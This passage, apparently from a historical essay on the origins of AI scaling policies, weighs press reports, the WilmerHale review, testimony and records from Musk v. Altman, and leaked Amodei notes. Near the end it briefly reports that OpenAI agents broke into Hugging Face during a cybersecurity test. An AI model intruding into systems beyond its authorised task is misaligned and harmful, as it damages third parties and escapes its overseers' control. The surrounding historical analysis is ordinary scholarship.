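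Others have attributed the firing to fears about safety. Nolan, for instance, wrote in 2025 that it was initially put down to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety". Toner rejected one version of this explanation soon after the crisis, writing in a statement printed by Fortune (2023) that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Yet Hao's sources said Sutskever believed that Altman's behavior was making sound safety decisions impossible.

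These two explanations overlap. A director who could not rely on what Altman said about safety approvals had a reason to fire him even if no current model seemed dangerous. That director could also truthfully deny wanting to slow the company down.

Altman's allies promoted a third explanation, that effective altruists had staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, and many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who was advising Altman, insisted that "rogue" members of the movement were behind the firing. The investor Reid Hoffman looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment, found nothing, and told Microsoft's chief executive that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness". Brian Chesky, the co-founder of Airbnb, passed criticism of the board to the journalist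 Kara Swisher. The word "coup" spread fast. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) had "boardroom coup" in the headline a day after the firing.

The people spreading this account had a lot at stake. OpenAI had been about to close an investment that valued it at $86 billion and would let many employees cash out shares. The lead investor paused the deal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. The account also explains little about where the complaints came from. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, gave him material for his memos. Murati told Farrow and Marantz that everything she shared with the board was accurate.

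Some people blamed the directors' inexperience. Sue Yoon, a former board member, described them as "J.V. people who've never done anything", meaning a junior team. Farrow told The Verge that some of those involved now acknowledge that they received bad legal advice, which led them to reduce their case to a phrase about candor and then refuse to take calls. This account persuasively explains why the firing failed, but it doesn't show that the board lacked good reasons for it.

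Which explanation is right matters for the history of scaling policies because each suggests a different motive for the Preparedness Framework. If the coup story were true, the framework might look like a concession to a faction that had just lost. If the directors mainly distrusted Altman, the crisis was about whether OpenAI's existing safety rules had any real effect, and a new written policy would have been one way to reassure people that they did. No reporter has produced evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw the framework either way.

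### The WilmerHale review

The directors who lost their seats agreed to leave only if their allegations were investigated. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told two people that the mere existence of an investigation would make him look guilty, though he denies this. He eventually agreed to a "review" of "recent events".

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation. They had joined the board after close conversations with Altman, who had texted Microsoft's chief executive a plan in which "bret handles the investigation". In its December update, OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale, which had investigated the collapses of Enron and WorldCom.

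In March 2024 OpenAI published a roughly 800-word summary of WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing. The firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

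The summary of WilmerHale's review clears Altman less fully than the headlines suggested. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require the board to fire him, but a board may fire a chief executive without being required to. The firm also found that the board's statement about candor accurately described its reasons. These findings leave open whether Altman misled anyone, which is what the departing directors wanted investigated.

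Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had released no full report because WilmerHale never wrote one. The lawyers briefed Summers and Taylor orally. A person close to the inquiry said they did so partly on the advice of the two directors' personal attorneys. Taylor said there had been "no need for a formal written report" and called the review "thorough and independent". Some of the lawyers involved said the review had followed the facts wherever they led.

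Six people with knowledge of the review told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit what outsiders learned. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at OpenAI, and others had been uncomfortable sharing concerns because they doubted they would stay anonymous. One employee, who had complained to Summers and Taylor, thought the investigators wanted "to acquit" Altman. Farrow and Marantz concluded that the investigators had spent much of the inquiry looking for clear criminality. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", though Farrow later acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

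The oral briefing leaves historians little evidence. The interview notes and collected documents may still exist, but lawyers' notes are usually confidential, and the two men who heard the findings could now remember them differently. The summary is also OpenAI's own description of an investigation it commissioned when it needed to reassure customers and investors. Its claim about product safety deserves some weight because Toner had already said something similar. But it does not show that the old board was satisfied with how OpenAI handled safety approvals, and Leike's and McCauley's e-mails suggest otherwise.

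### Anonymous sources and repeated stories

Many of the people who described these events spoke anonymously, and some had reasons to hurt rivals or protect companies. Farrow and Marantz found that intermediaries connected to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had been circulating dozens of pages of damaging material about Altman. The two reporters spent months checking the most serious rumor about his private life and found no evidence for it. This is a reason to trust their reporting more and to be cautious about claims published after less checking.

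Anonymous sources differ in how much they could know. Hao attributes some of Sutskever's private fears to people "familiar with his thinking", who may have heard them from him or guessed. Even direct quotations can be unreliable. According to Hao, Sutskever told fellow directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". In the *New Yorker* version he says "his finger on the button", without "for AGI". The difference matters little here, but a change this small could mislead a historian tracing the wording of a policy.

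The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023), The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* and Futurism all relied on the *Times* for the story of Altman's e-mail about Toner's paper, so a reader who finds the e-mail in all four outlets still has one source for it. The *Times* had "viewed" the e-mail, but The Daily Beast changed this to "obtained".

News outlets distorted the WilmerHale findings more seriously. Good Morning America reported that Altman's removal "wasn't warranted", a much stronger claim than the actual finding that his conduct did not require it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) attributed the findings to "a report", and OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report". Nobody wrote such a report, so anyone who relied on these articles might spend months trying to obtain it.

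The *New Yorker* investigation was also misreported within hours. Farrow and Marantz had written that some directors took Sutskever's memos as "confirmation" of what they already believed about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) changed "confirmation" to "proof" and included papers by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the firing, among the documents that directors had supposedly seen.

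Reporters were also drawn to personalities. Al-Sibai's article on Hagey's excerpt is labeled "Drama!", and Hao describes Sutskever telling new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. Farrow and Marantz mention Altman's cars and a sheikh's superyacht. Some of these details bear on Altman's finances. But a reporter investigating whether Altman lied will treat a safety review as something he may have lied about, and has little reason to ask who designed the review or what its rules were.

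### The missing Preparedness Framework

This reporting barely covers how OpenAI drafted the Preparedness Framework. Farrow and Marantz never mention the framework or Aleksander Mądry in their article of some 16,000 words. They mention Anthropic's RSP only briefly, to report that the company weakened it in 2026. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast discussion of the article, covers possible fraud, safety problems and national security.

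The closest their article comes to an origin story is its account of the superalignment team. In his e-mail to the Berkeley doctoral student who later joined OpenAI, Altman suggested that the billion dollars might endow a research prize. Over several meetings in spring 2023, he stopped mentioning a prize and began to argue for a team inside OpenAI, which the company announced that July. This is a rare case where outsiders can see how a safety commitment changed before its announcement, because someone who was in the meetings described them to a reporter.

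Nobody has done the same for the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI was working on it during the weeks that journalists have studied most closely. Some of the hundreds of people they interviewed probably knew who was writing it. Hagey, Hao, Farrow and Marantz may have notes on the subject that they had no reason to publish, and a historian could ask them for those notes.

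## Court records from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

US courts can order people to hand over internal messages that reporters can only request. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed messages between its executives, e-mails from its founding, parts of a co-founder's diary, and sworn testimony from most of the people involved in Sam Altman's firing. The suit was about money and nonprofit status, so its records help with the history of safety policies only where those policies overlapped with these subjects.

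### The case and the verdict

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed another in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust by building a business on a nonprofit he had funded, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, and he wanted OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company reversed and both men removed from its leadership.

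The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily log of the trial. The statute of limitations had given him two to three years to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he planned to appeal.

Because the verdict was about timing, the jury did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, whether Altman had lied to the board, or whether OpenAI had neglected safety reviews. OpenAI won without a finding in its favor on any of these questions, so a historian has to weigh the testimony about them like any other testimony.

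### How a private message becomes an exhibit

In discovery, each side requests documents from the other and can subpoena people outside the case, but nobody has to produce documents that weren't requested. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever wrote one memo to OpenAI's directors about Altman and another about Brockman. At Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had never received the Brockman memo. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Molo's team had known about it and never requested it, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

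Later that month, a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand over the "Brockman memo" and sit for a second deposition about his stake in OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says*, 2025). Sutskever had sent his memos as disappearing e-mails because he feared leaks, so they may survive only because lawyers kept copies. Document discovery does not capture messages that people successfully deleted or decisions they made out loud.

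Federal rules also limit a party's demands to material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI suspected Musk of using the first lawsuit to learn about its technology and asked the court to police his demands carefully. In the federal case, the magistrate judge ruled that Altman's firing was relevant, but Agnolucci repeatedly objected that questions about how the board had worked went beyond that ruling. She also refused to make Sutskever available for more than seven hours, and a lawyer with that little time is unlikely to ask who drafted a safety policy.

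Privilege also excludes confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Agnolucci used it to stop Sutskever from repeating what his lawyers had told him about who else had the Brockman memo. Privilege could hide much of the history of scaling policies, since a company's lawyers probably commented on the drafts. But a party that withholds documents normally has to give the other side a list of them, with dates, authors and recipients. Such a list could show that a draft of the Preparedness Framework went to the legal department on a certain day, even if nobody outside OpenAI ever read the draft.

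Documents that pass these tests reach the other side's lawyers but not the public. The court's protective order let the parties restrict access to sensitive material, and Sutskever's lawyers had designated his deposition "highly confidential" from the outset. Agnolucci also told him not to put a value on his OpenAI shares. That figure became known through a text message that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent during the November 2023 crisis. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares or $29 billion with them, a difference of $4 billion.

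Lightcap's message was among thousands of pages that became public in January 2026. The journalist Alex Heath went through them for highlights in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Most material from discovery stays private unless someone files it with the court, usually to support a motion. The public has a presumptive right to see court filings, so a judge needs a reason to keep them sealed. But lawyers file the pages that help their argument and leave out the rest. The public transcript of Sutskever's deposition jumps from page 132 to page 166, and from page 169 to page 300.

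At trial, each side chooses the exhibits it thinks will persuade a jury, and the judge decides which ones the jury may see. Marks can also be added to copies during a case. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy noted that Musk's team had shown him documents with passages already highlighted, and that none of the highlighting was in the originals. Someone who found one of those copies in an archive could easily conclude that an OpenAI executive had highlighted it in 2023.

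### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board fired Altman. According to Mira Murati, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She checked on Slack with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his reply did not match what Altman had told her.

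Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The directors had already heard Sutskever's complaints about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He therefore chose the contents to support a case against Altman and had no reason to include messages showing how the DSB normally worked.

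When Eddy questioned him two years later, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in the DSB section, and most or all of those in the whole memo, had come from Murati. He said he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was secondhand, which he now considered "an invitation for further investigation".

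In her deposition, McCauley agreed that Altman's alleged misrepresentation about GPT-4 Turbo was one of the incidents behind his firing, and added, "we saw screenshots to that effect". The court then heard Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

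| Layer | Date | What the person knew firsthand | Basis for the claim about Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon's Slack reply | 2023 | His own opinion about the review | None needed; he was answering Murati |
| Sutskever's memo | Autumn 2023 | Nothing about this review | Murati and her screenshots |
| McCauley's deposition | 2025 | What the directors saw | The screenshots |
| Sutskever's deposition | 1 October 2025 | How he put the memo together | Murati |
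| Murati's deposition | Played 6 May 2026 | What Altman told her and what Kwon replied | Her own memory and messages |

These five layers go back to two people, Murati and Kwon, and Kwon's message reached the directors through Murati. If Murati would be three times as likely to make this accusation if it were true as if it were false, her word alone would multiply the odds that it is true by three. Four equally reliable, independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, but four people repeating Murati would still multiply them only by three. Kwon's message adds some evidence of its own because he wrote it at the time, without knowing that it would become part of a case against Altman.

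Kwon's reply might prove less than it seems to, depending on what Altman said. If Altman told Murati that Kwon thought the review unnecessary, as the heading in Sutskever's memo implies, then the reply directly contradicts him. If Altman said that "the legal department" thought so, as the press reported from Murati's testimony, he might have heard it from another lawyer. Eddy seemed to be testing a similar possibility when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title.

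Even the name of the model in press coverage of a deposition can come from another source. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a press report on the deposition, took the name GPT-4 Turbo from the *New Yorker* investigation, which had already published the allegation. The lawyers' questions to McCauley and Sutskever support identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

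Murati also testified that she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to AI Directory, a website that summarized her evidence. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified the next day. Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper, reported that Molo asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about a hypothetical case, not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. If Murati is right, the DSB reviewed the model because an executive insisted on it, and the episode reflects better on the safety process than either side suggested. The DSB's records would show whether it reviewed the model and when.

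For the history of scaling policies, the dispute matters more than whether Altman lied, because it suggests that in the autumn of 2023 senior people at OpenAI could disagree about whether their main safety rule covered a particular model. The Preparedness Framework, published six weeks after GPT-4 Turbo's debut, tied testing to measured growth in effective compute, which left less room for disagreement. The dispute may have contributed to this change, but no public record connects them, and OpenAI could have adopted a numerical trigger because Anthropic had one.

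Murati may not have seen her criticism of Altman as a safety complaint. She testified that it was "completely management related". Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings.

### India, and the directors' testimony on safety reviews

Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher, was the trial's main witness from inside OpenAI's safety teams. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. She said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI should "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

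Daniel Kokotajlo had already described the India release in 2024, and Microsoft had confirmed it. The *New Yorker* had called the model an early ChatGPT, but Campbell called it a version of GPT-4, as did Kokotajlo and the lawyer who questioned McCauley about it. That makes it more likely that the model was above the DSB's threshold. Campbell's remark about precedents also clearly explains one reason to adopt a scaling policy early, which is that a company can practice following its rules while mistakes still do little harm. She said this in 2026, though, and she and her colleagues may not have put it that way at the time.

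Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. She also agreed that developing commercial AI products took a lot of computing power, but said OpenAI did not necessarily need it to achieve its mission. The first concession hurt Musk's standing as a defender of safety but has little bearing on what happened in India. Both statements are useful to historians because she made them when answering hostile questions, which journalists and podcast hosts seldom ask a whistleblower.

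Toner and McCauley spoke about safety reviews from the board's perspective. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says*, a reporter's note from the courtroom. This is faint praise, but it came from one of Altman's main critics, and it suggests that OpenAI was already improving its reviews before it had a scaling policy.

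McCauley confirmed six incidents that had led to the firing. Three were about safety reviews: GPT-4 Turbo, the India test, and Altman's claim, which the *New Yorker* dated to the December 2022 board meeting, that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. In Heath's extracts, nearly all the detail is in the lawyer's questions, to which McCauley mostly answered "yes" or "Yes, that was a factor". The judge told the jury that lawyers' questions are not facts, and the same caution applies to anyone quoting the transcript. McCauley swore that these incidents had mattered to the board, but she did not describe how the DSB had reached its decisions, because nobody asked her to in those passages.

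Toner also cited Altman's slowness to agree on an AI safety expert for the board. In 2023 the directors considered four candidates, including Paul Christiano, who was developing the idea of scaling policies at about that time. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over the appointment, and that he generally preferred people with a background in commercial startups. If the directors interviewed Christiano, they may have heard about his proposal directly, months before OpenAI published its own version. Notes from the director search could therefore be more useful for this history than the records of the dispute over Altman's honesty.

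Sutskever testified in his deposition that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said the idea was dropped very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other, and he opposed the merger. If the merger had gone through, the people who had adopted the RSP two months earlier would have been running OpenAI while its staff finished the Preparedness Framework. His account does not suggest that anyone on the call mentioned either policy.

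Eddy had Sutskever confirm that Toner and Holden Karnofsky both once had ties to Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky is related to Dario Amodei by marriage. The answers were accurate as far as Sutskever knew, but Eddy chose the questions to make Altman's firing look like the work of people friendly to Anthropic. Many of the same people appear in the history of the RSP, so a historian could easily adopt her insinuation along with the facts.

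Researchers can also use sworn testimony to check press reports. Molo and Eddy both showed Sutskever a *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, and he said he had not spoken to her for it. He confirmed her report that he had been waiting for a board on which Altman's friends were not in the majority. He denied her report that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. His denial may be accurate, or he may remember the episode differently after seeing how employees reacted. He also had reasons to be careful, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

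### Brockman's diary and the founding e-mails

Brockman kept a private journal, and Musk's lawyers read parts of it to the jury. The journal is valuable to historians because he wrote it at the time and for himself. The entries that got the most attention date from 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company and how much of it Musk would control. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote that August. He also worried that turning OpenAI into a for-profit would mean "a very nasty fight".

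Musk's lawyers wanted Brockman's diary for one line about money, which has been reported in two versions. In Heath's extract from Brockman's deposition, it is a question, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" KTVU, reporting from the courtroom, quoted it as "Financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars", which sounds more like a calculation he had already made. Reports of Murati's testimony also conflict. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she accuses Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk, probably by mistake, as he had left OpenAI's board in 2018. The diary pages and the video of her testimony were both in evidence, so nobody needs to rely on what a reporter heard.

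None of the diary entries reported in the news is about safety rules. If Brockman, OpenAI's president, was still keeping a journal in late 2023, he might have recorded what he thought of the new framework, but such an entry would not have helped Musk's case.

*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by The Verge's Hayden Field, summarizes dozens of exhibits, including e-mails from OpenAI's founding. In October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, Altman suggested to Musk that the two of them be the first members of a "Safety Board", which would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he proposed that the new lab's bylaws require its directors' consent before it released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". He also wanted to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts.

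Altman's idea that a panel should be able to stop a release predates OpenAI itself, and came seven years before ChatGPT and nearly eight before the RSP. This supports the view that scaling policies grew out of what founders already believed, but only in part, because his proposals covered releasing a technology, not building it, and did not include tests or thresholds. He was also asking Musk to commit $100 million and knew that Musk was afraid of AI, so he had a reason to sound careful. Nobody has traced a connection between the Safety Board of 2015 and the DSB of 2022. The similar names may reflect a continuous tradition or just an obvious choice of words.

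Joshua Achiam, testifying for OpenAI, said that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he told Musk that racing to build human-level AI would be reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. He said Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave him a golden trophy of a jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, and the story makes Musk look bad, but it would be an odd thing to invent. It is evidence that Amodei worried about racing long before attention to the issue rose in 2023.

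### What nobody asked about

None of Field's summaries, which cover the exhibits released up to 1 May 2026, mentions the Preparedness Framework, and none of the listed exhibits dates from the second half of 2023, when OpenAI wrote and published it. An exhibit that mentions the framework may still turn up, because summaries can omit details and lawyers introduced more evidence over the following two weeks. In the reported testimony, the closest reference came from Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He listed the preparedness team among several groups, with about 200 people in all, that work on safety at the company. He also said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined eight months after the framework was published, too late to describe how it began.

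The gap exists because Musk had to prove what the founders promised him when he was donating, and that they later broke the promise, so his lawyers looked for evidence about donations, corporate structure and deals with Microsoft. Safety came up mostly in connection with Altman's firing, where the question was whether Altman was honest. OpenAI's lawyers had no more reason than Musk's to bring up the framework's drafting, which might have led to questions about what earlier drafts contained.

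The judge narrowed the subject further before the jury came in on 30 April, when she said "We aren't going to get into issues of catastrophe or extinction", according to Lopatto and Robertson, who covered the trial live for The Verge. One of Musk's lawyers protested that "We all could die as the result of artificial intelligence." The judge had also ruled out the safety details of particular products, though she allowed limited questions about whether for-profit companies have worse incentives. Excluding catastrophe was reasonable in a case about a charity's assets, but it left the lawyers little room to ask why a company would want a scaling policy, since these policies exist to prevent catastrophes.

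Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not defendants. An April 2025 filing (OpenAI, 2025) listed the clients on OpenAI's side as Altman, Brockman and 21 OpenAI companies, partnerships and investment funds. Musk's team could have subpoenaed relevant papers from a competitor, but how Anthropic's board came to approve the RSP had nothing to do with his donations. As a result, historians can now read what OpenAI's executives texted one another about equity in November 2023, but almost none of the internal records of Anthropic, which published the first scaling policy.

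### The tobacco archive

Lawsuits against American tobacco companies show how many more documents litigation can produce. Many states sued the companies in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers. Minnesota settled in May 1998, and 46 other states signed a joint settlement that November. Besides paying billions of dollars, the companies had to open a depository of their internal documents to the public and put the documents online at their own expense until 2010. A federal court later extended this duty. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps a searchable archive of more than 14 million documents.

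The archive lets historians trace how a tobacco industry pledge originated inside the companies, which nobody can yet do for scaling policies. On 4 January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to cancer, cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They promised to fund research and to treat people's health as their most important responsibility. Like a scaling policy, it was a voluntary pledge made at a time of public alarm, and the published text reveals little about why the companies made it. The archive contains papers from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which planned the campaign after company presidents met at a New York hotel in December 1953. Those papers show who proposed what, and when. The comparison is only about evidence, and does not imply that AI companies' pledges are as cynical as that one turned out to be.

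Three things made the tobacco archive possible. The plaintiffs demanded documents about health, the subject historians later wanted to study. The Minnesota judge ordered the release of about 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to keep privileged, after finding evidence that the companies had used lawyers to conceal fraud. The states had enough power to make publication a condition of settling.

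Musk's case had none of these advantages, and its unpublished records may not survive. Protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents once the case and any appeals end. OpenAI would still have its originals but would no longer have to preserve them for this lawsuit.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI over safety in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

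To support these claims, the states will want to know what OpenAI's staff had found before each release and what its executives did about it. That could uncover records of release decisions, including minutes from the DSB and its successor, the Safety Advisory Group. It may not reveal much about how OpenAI drafted the Preparedness Framework, because the 2023 version dealt with catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction, and the complaints are mainly about harm to individual users.

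California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 looks more promising. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Cybersecurity was one of the four areas in the original framework. California's lawyers could ask how OpenAI had rated the models in that area and which safeguards its own rules required. To show that the company had foreseen the danger, they could request drafts and colleagues' comments going back to 2023, along with any warnings the writers considered but left out.

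OpenAI will probably object that documents from 2023 are too old to be relevant, and a judge might agree. The suits could also settle before the parties exchange many documents, and the settlement terms would then determine what becomes public. State attorneys general can insist on publication, as their predecessors did with the tobacco companies. Historians who want the framework's drafts would do well to ask them to do so before negotiations begin.

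## Leaked notes, e-mails and memos

Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask for Anthropic's papers, but some private writing by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, became public shortly before the trial. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz described more than 200 pages of documents relating to Amodei, who worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020. The documents include his notes under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". They were released without a court order or any company's agreement.

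Leaked documents can be more candid than a company's announcements, and they are available without a lawsuit. But someone chose which ones to leak, and readers seldom learn who it was.

### What outsiders have of Amodei's notes

Farrow and Marantz reported that colleagues had circulated the collection in Silicon Valley before it became public, but did not name the person who gave it to them. The number of people who handled the files matters because each new copy could omit a page or include a later comment.

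The public has only the excerpts that the two reporters chose. At a guess of 300 words a page, 200 pages would come to about 60,000 words. The *New Yorker* article has some 16,000 words, most of them the reporters' own, so it could have reproduced well under a quarter of the collection. The reporters were also writing about whether people could trust Altman, so if Amodei wrote down an early idea for testing dangerous capabilities, they had little reason to quote it.

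Tech Brew described the collection as over 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. But in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, Farrow and Marantz mention his notes and "the other documents related to him". Someone who relied on Tech Brew's summary could attribute a sentence from a colleague's e-mail to Amodei.

It is also unclear when he wrote each part. Farrow and Marantz describe him as "continuing to assemble notes", which suggests that he kept them as events unfolded, but the title "My Experience with OpenAI" sounds retrospective. An entry about OpenAI's Charter would be a contemporaneous source if he wrote it in 2018, but a retrospective account by someone about to leave if he wrote it in 2020. The files' creation dates might settle the question, unless copying reset them.

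Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival and still dislikes Altman. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, a summary of an article by Keach Hagey, he called Altman "mendacious" in an internal message in 2026. He could have gained a great deal from Altman's removal during the November 2023 crisis. Sutskever later testified that he didn't know which side had first suggested that Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, but Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei.

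Amodei wrote at least some of the notes before he had a company to promote, so commercial rivalry explains a leak better than it explains their contents. Personal grievance could have affected the contents. Hagey found plenty of evidence that Amodei's group left OpenAI over safety, but also that he felt overlooked. He fought with Greg Brockman over control of the language models and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In the notes he wrote of Altman that "His words were almost certainly bullshit". Given this anger, historians can trust the notes as a record of what upset him, but should be more careful with his account of other people's motives.

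Amodei later gave a calmer explanation in a June 2026 interview quoted by Business Today (2026). He said he saw no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share. The notes suggest that he did argue for years, including about a written promise.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

Amodei says he began drafting OpenAI's Charter in early 2018 and pressed for its most unusual clause. OpenAI published the Charter that April, so if he is right, the text took about three months. In the introduction, OpenAI credited two years of refining its strategy and feedback from many people inside and outside the company. Amodei could still have written the first draft. Successive drafts with names attached would show whether he also wrote the clause or only argued for it.

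*Their principles*, a commentary on OpenAI's changing statements of purpose, reproduces the OpenAI clause that insiders called "merge and assist": if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause has the if-then form of a scaling policy but works differently.

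| | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Anthropic's RSP, version 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety-conscious rival is close to building AGI | Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its own models' capabilities |
| How the company would know | An estimate of the rival's chances | Regular tests of its own models |
| What it must do | Stop competing and help the rival | Pause scaling or delay release |
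| Danger addressed | A race that leaves no time for safety | A model too dangerous for its safeguards |

The clause is good evidence that, years before ChatGPT and the 2023 rise in attention, a future founder of Anthropic wanted a company to commit in writing to giving up something valuable. This supports the view that scaling policies grew partly out of what founders already believed.

This evidence shows much less about where the policies came from. The Charter's clause contains no capability tests or list of safeguards, which take up most of a scaling policy. When Amodei described the origin of the RSP in 2024, he started with his conversation with Christiano in late 2022, and their first idea was a cap on scaling. OpenAI traced its Preparedness Framework to iterative deployment, which *Their principles* describes as the organizing idea of the company's newer principles. OpenAI also wrote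 the framework about three years after Amodei had left. A concern about racing could have led him to both the clause and the RSP without one being a model for the other.

His company's position on racing also changed. Under the Charter, a safe rival's lead was a reason to stop, but by 2026 Anthropic was citing competitors' progress as a reason not to pause alone. These positions are compatible if the competitors are reckless, but the difference makes it harder to trace the current RSP directly to the Charter.

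### The Microsoft deal of 2019

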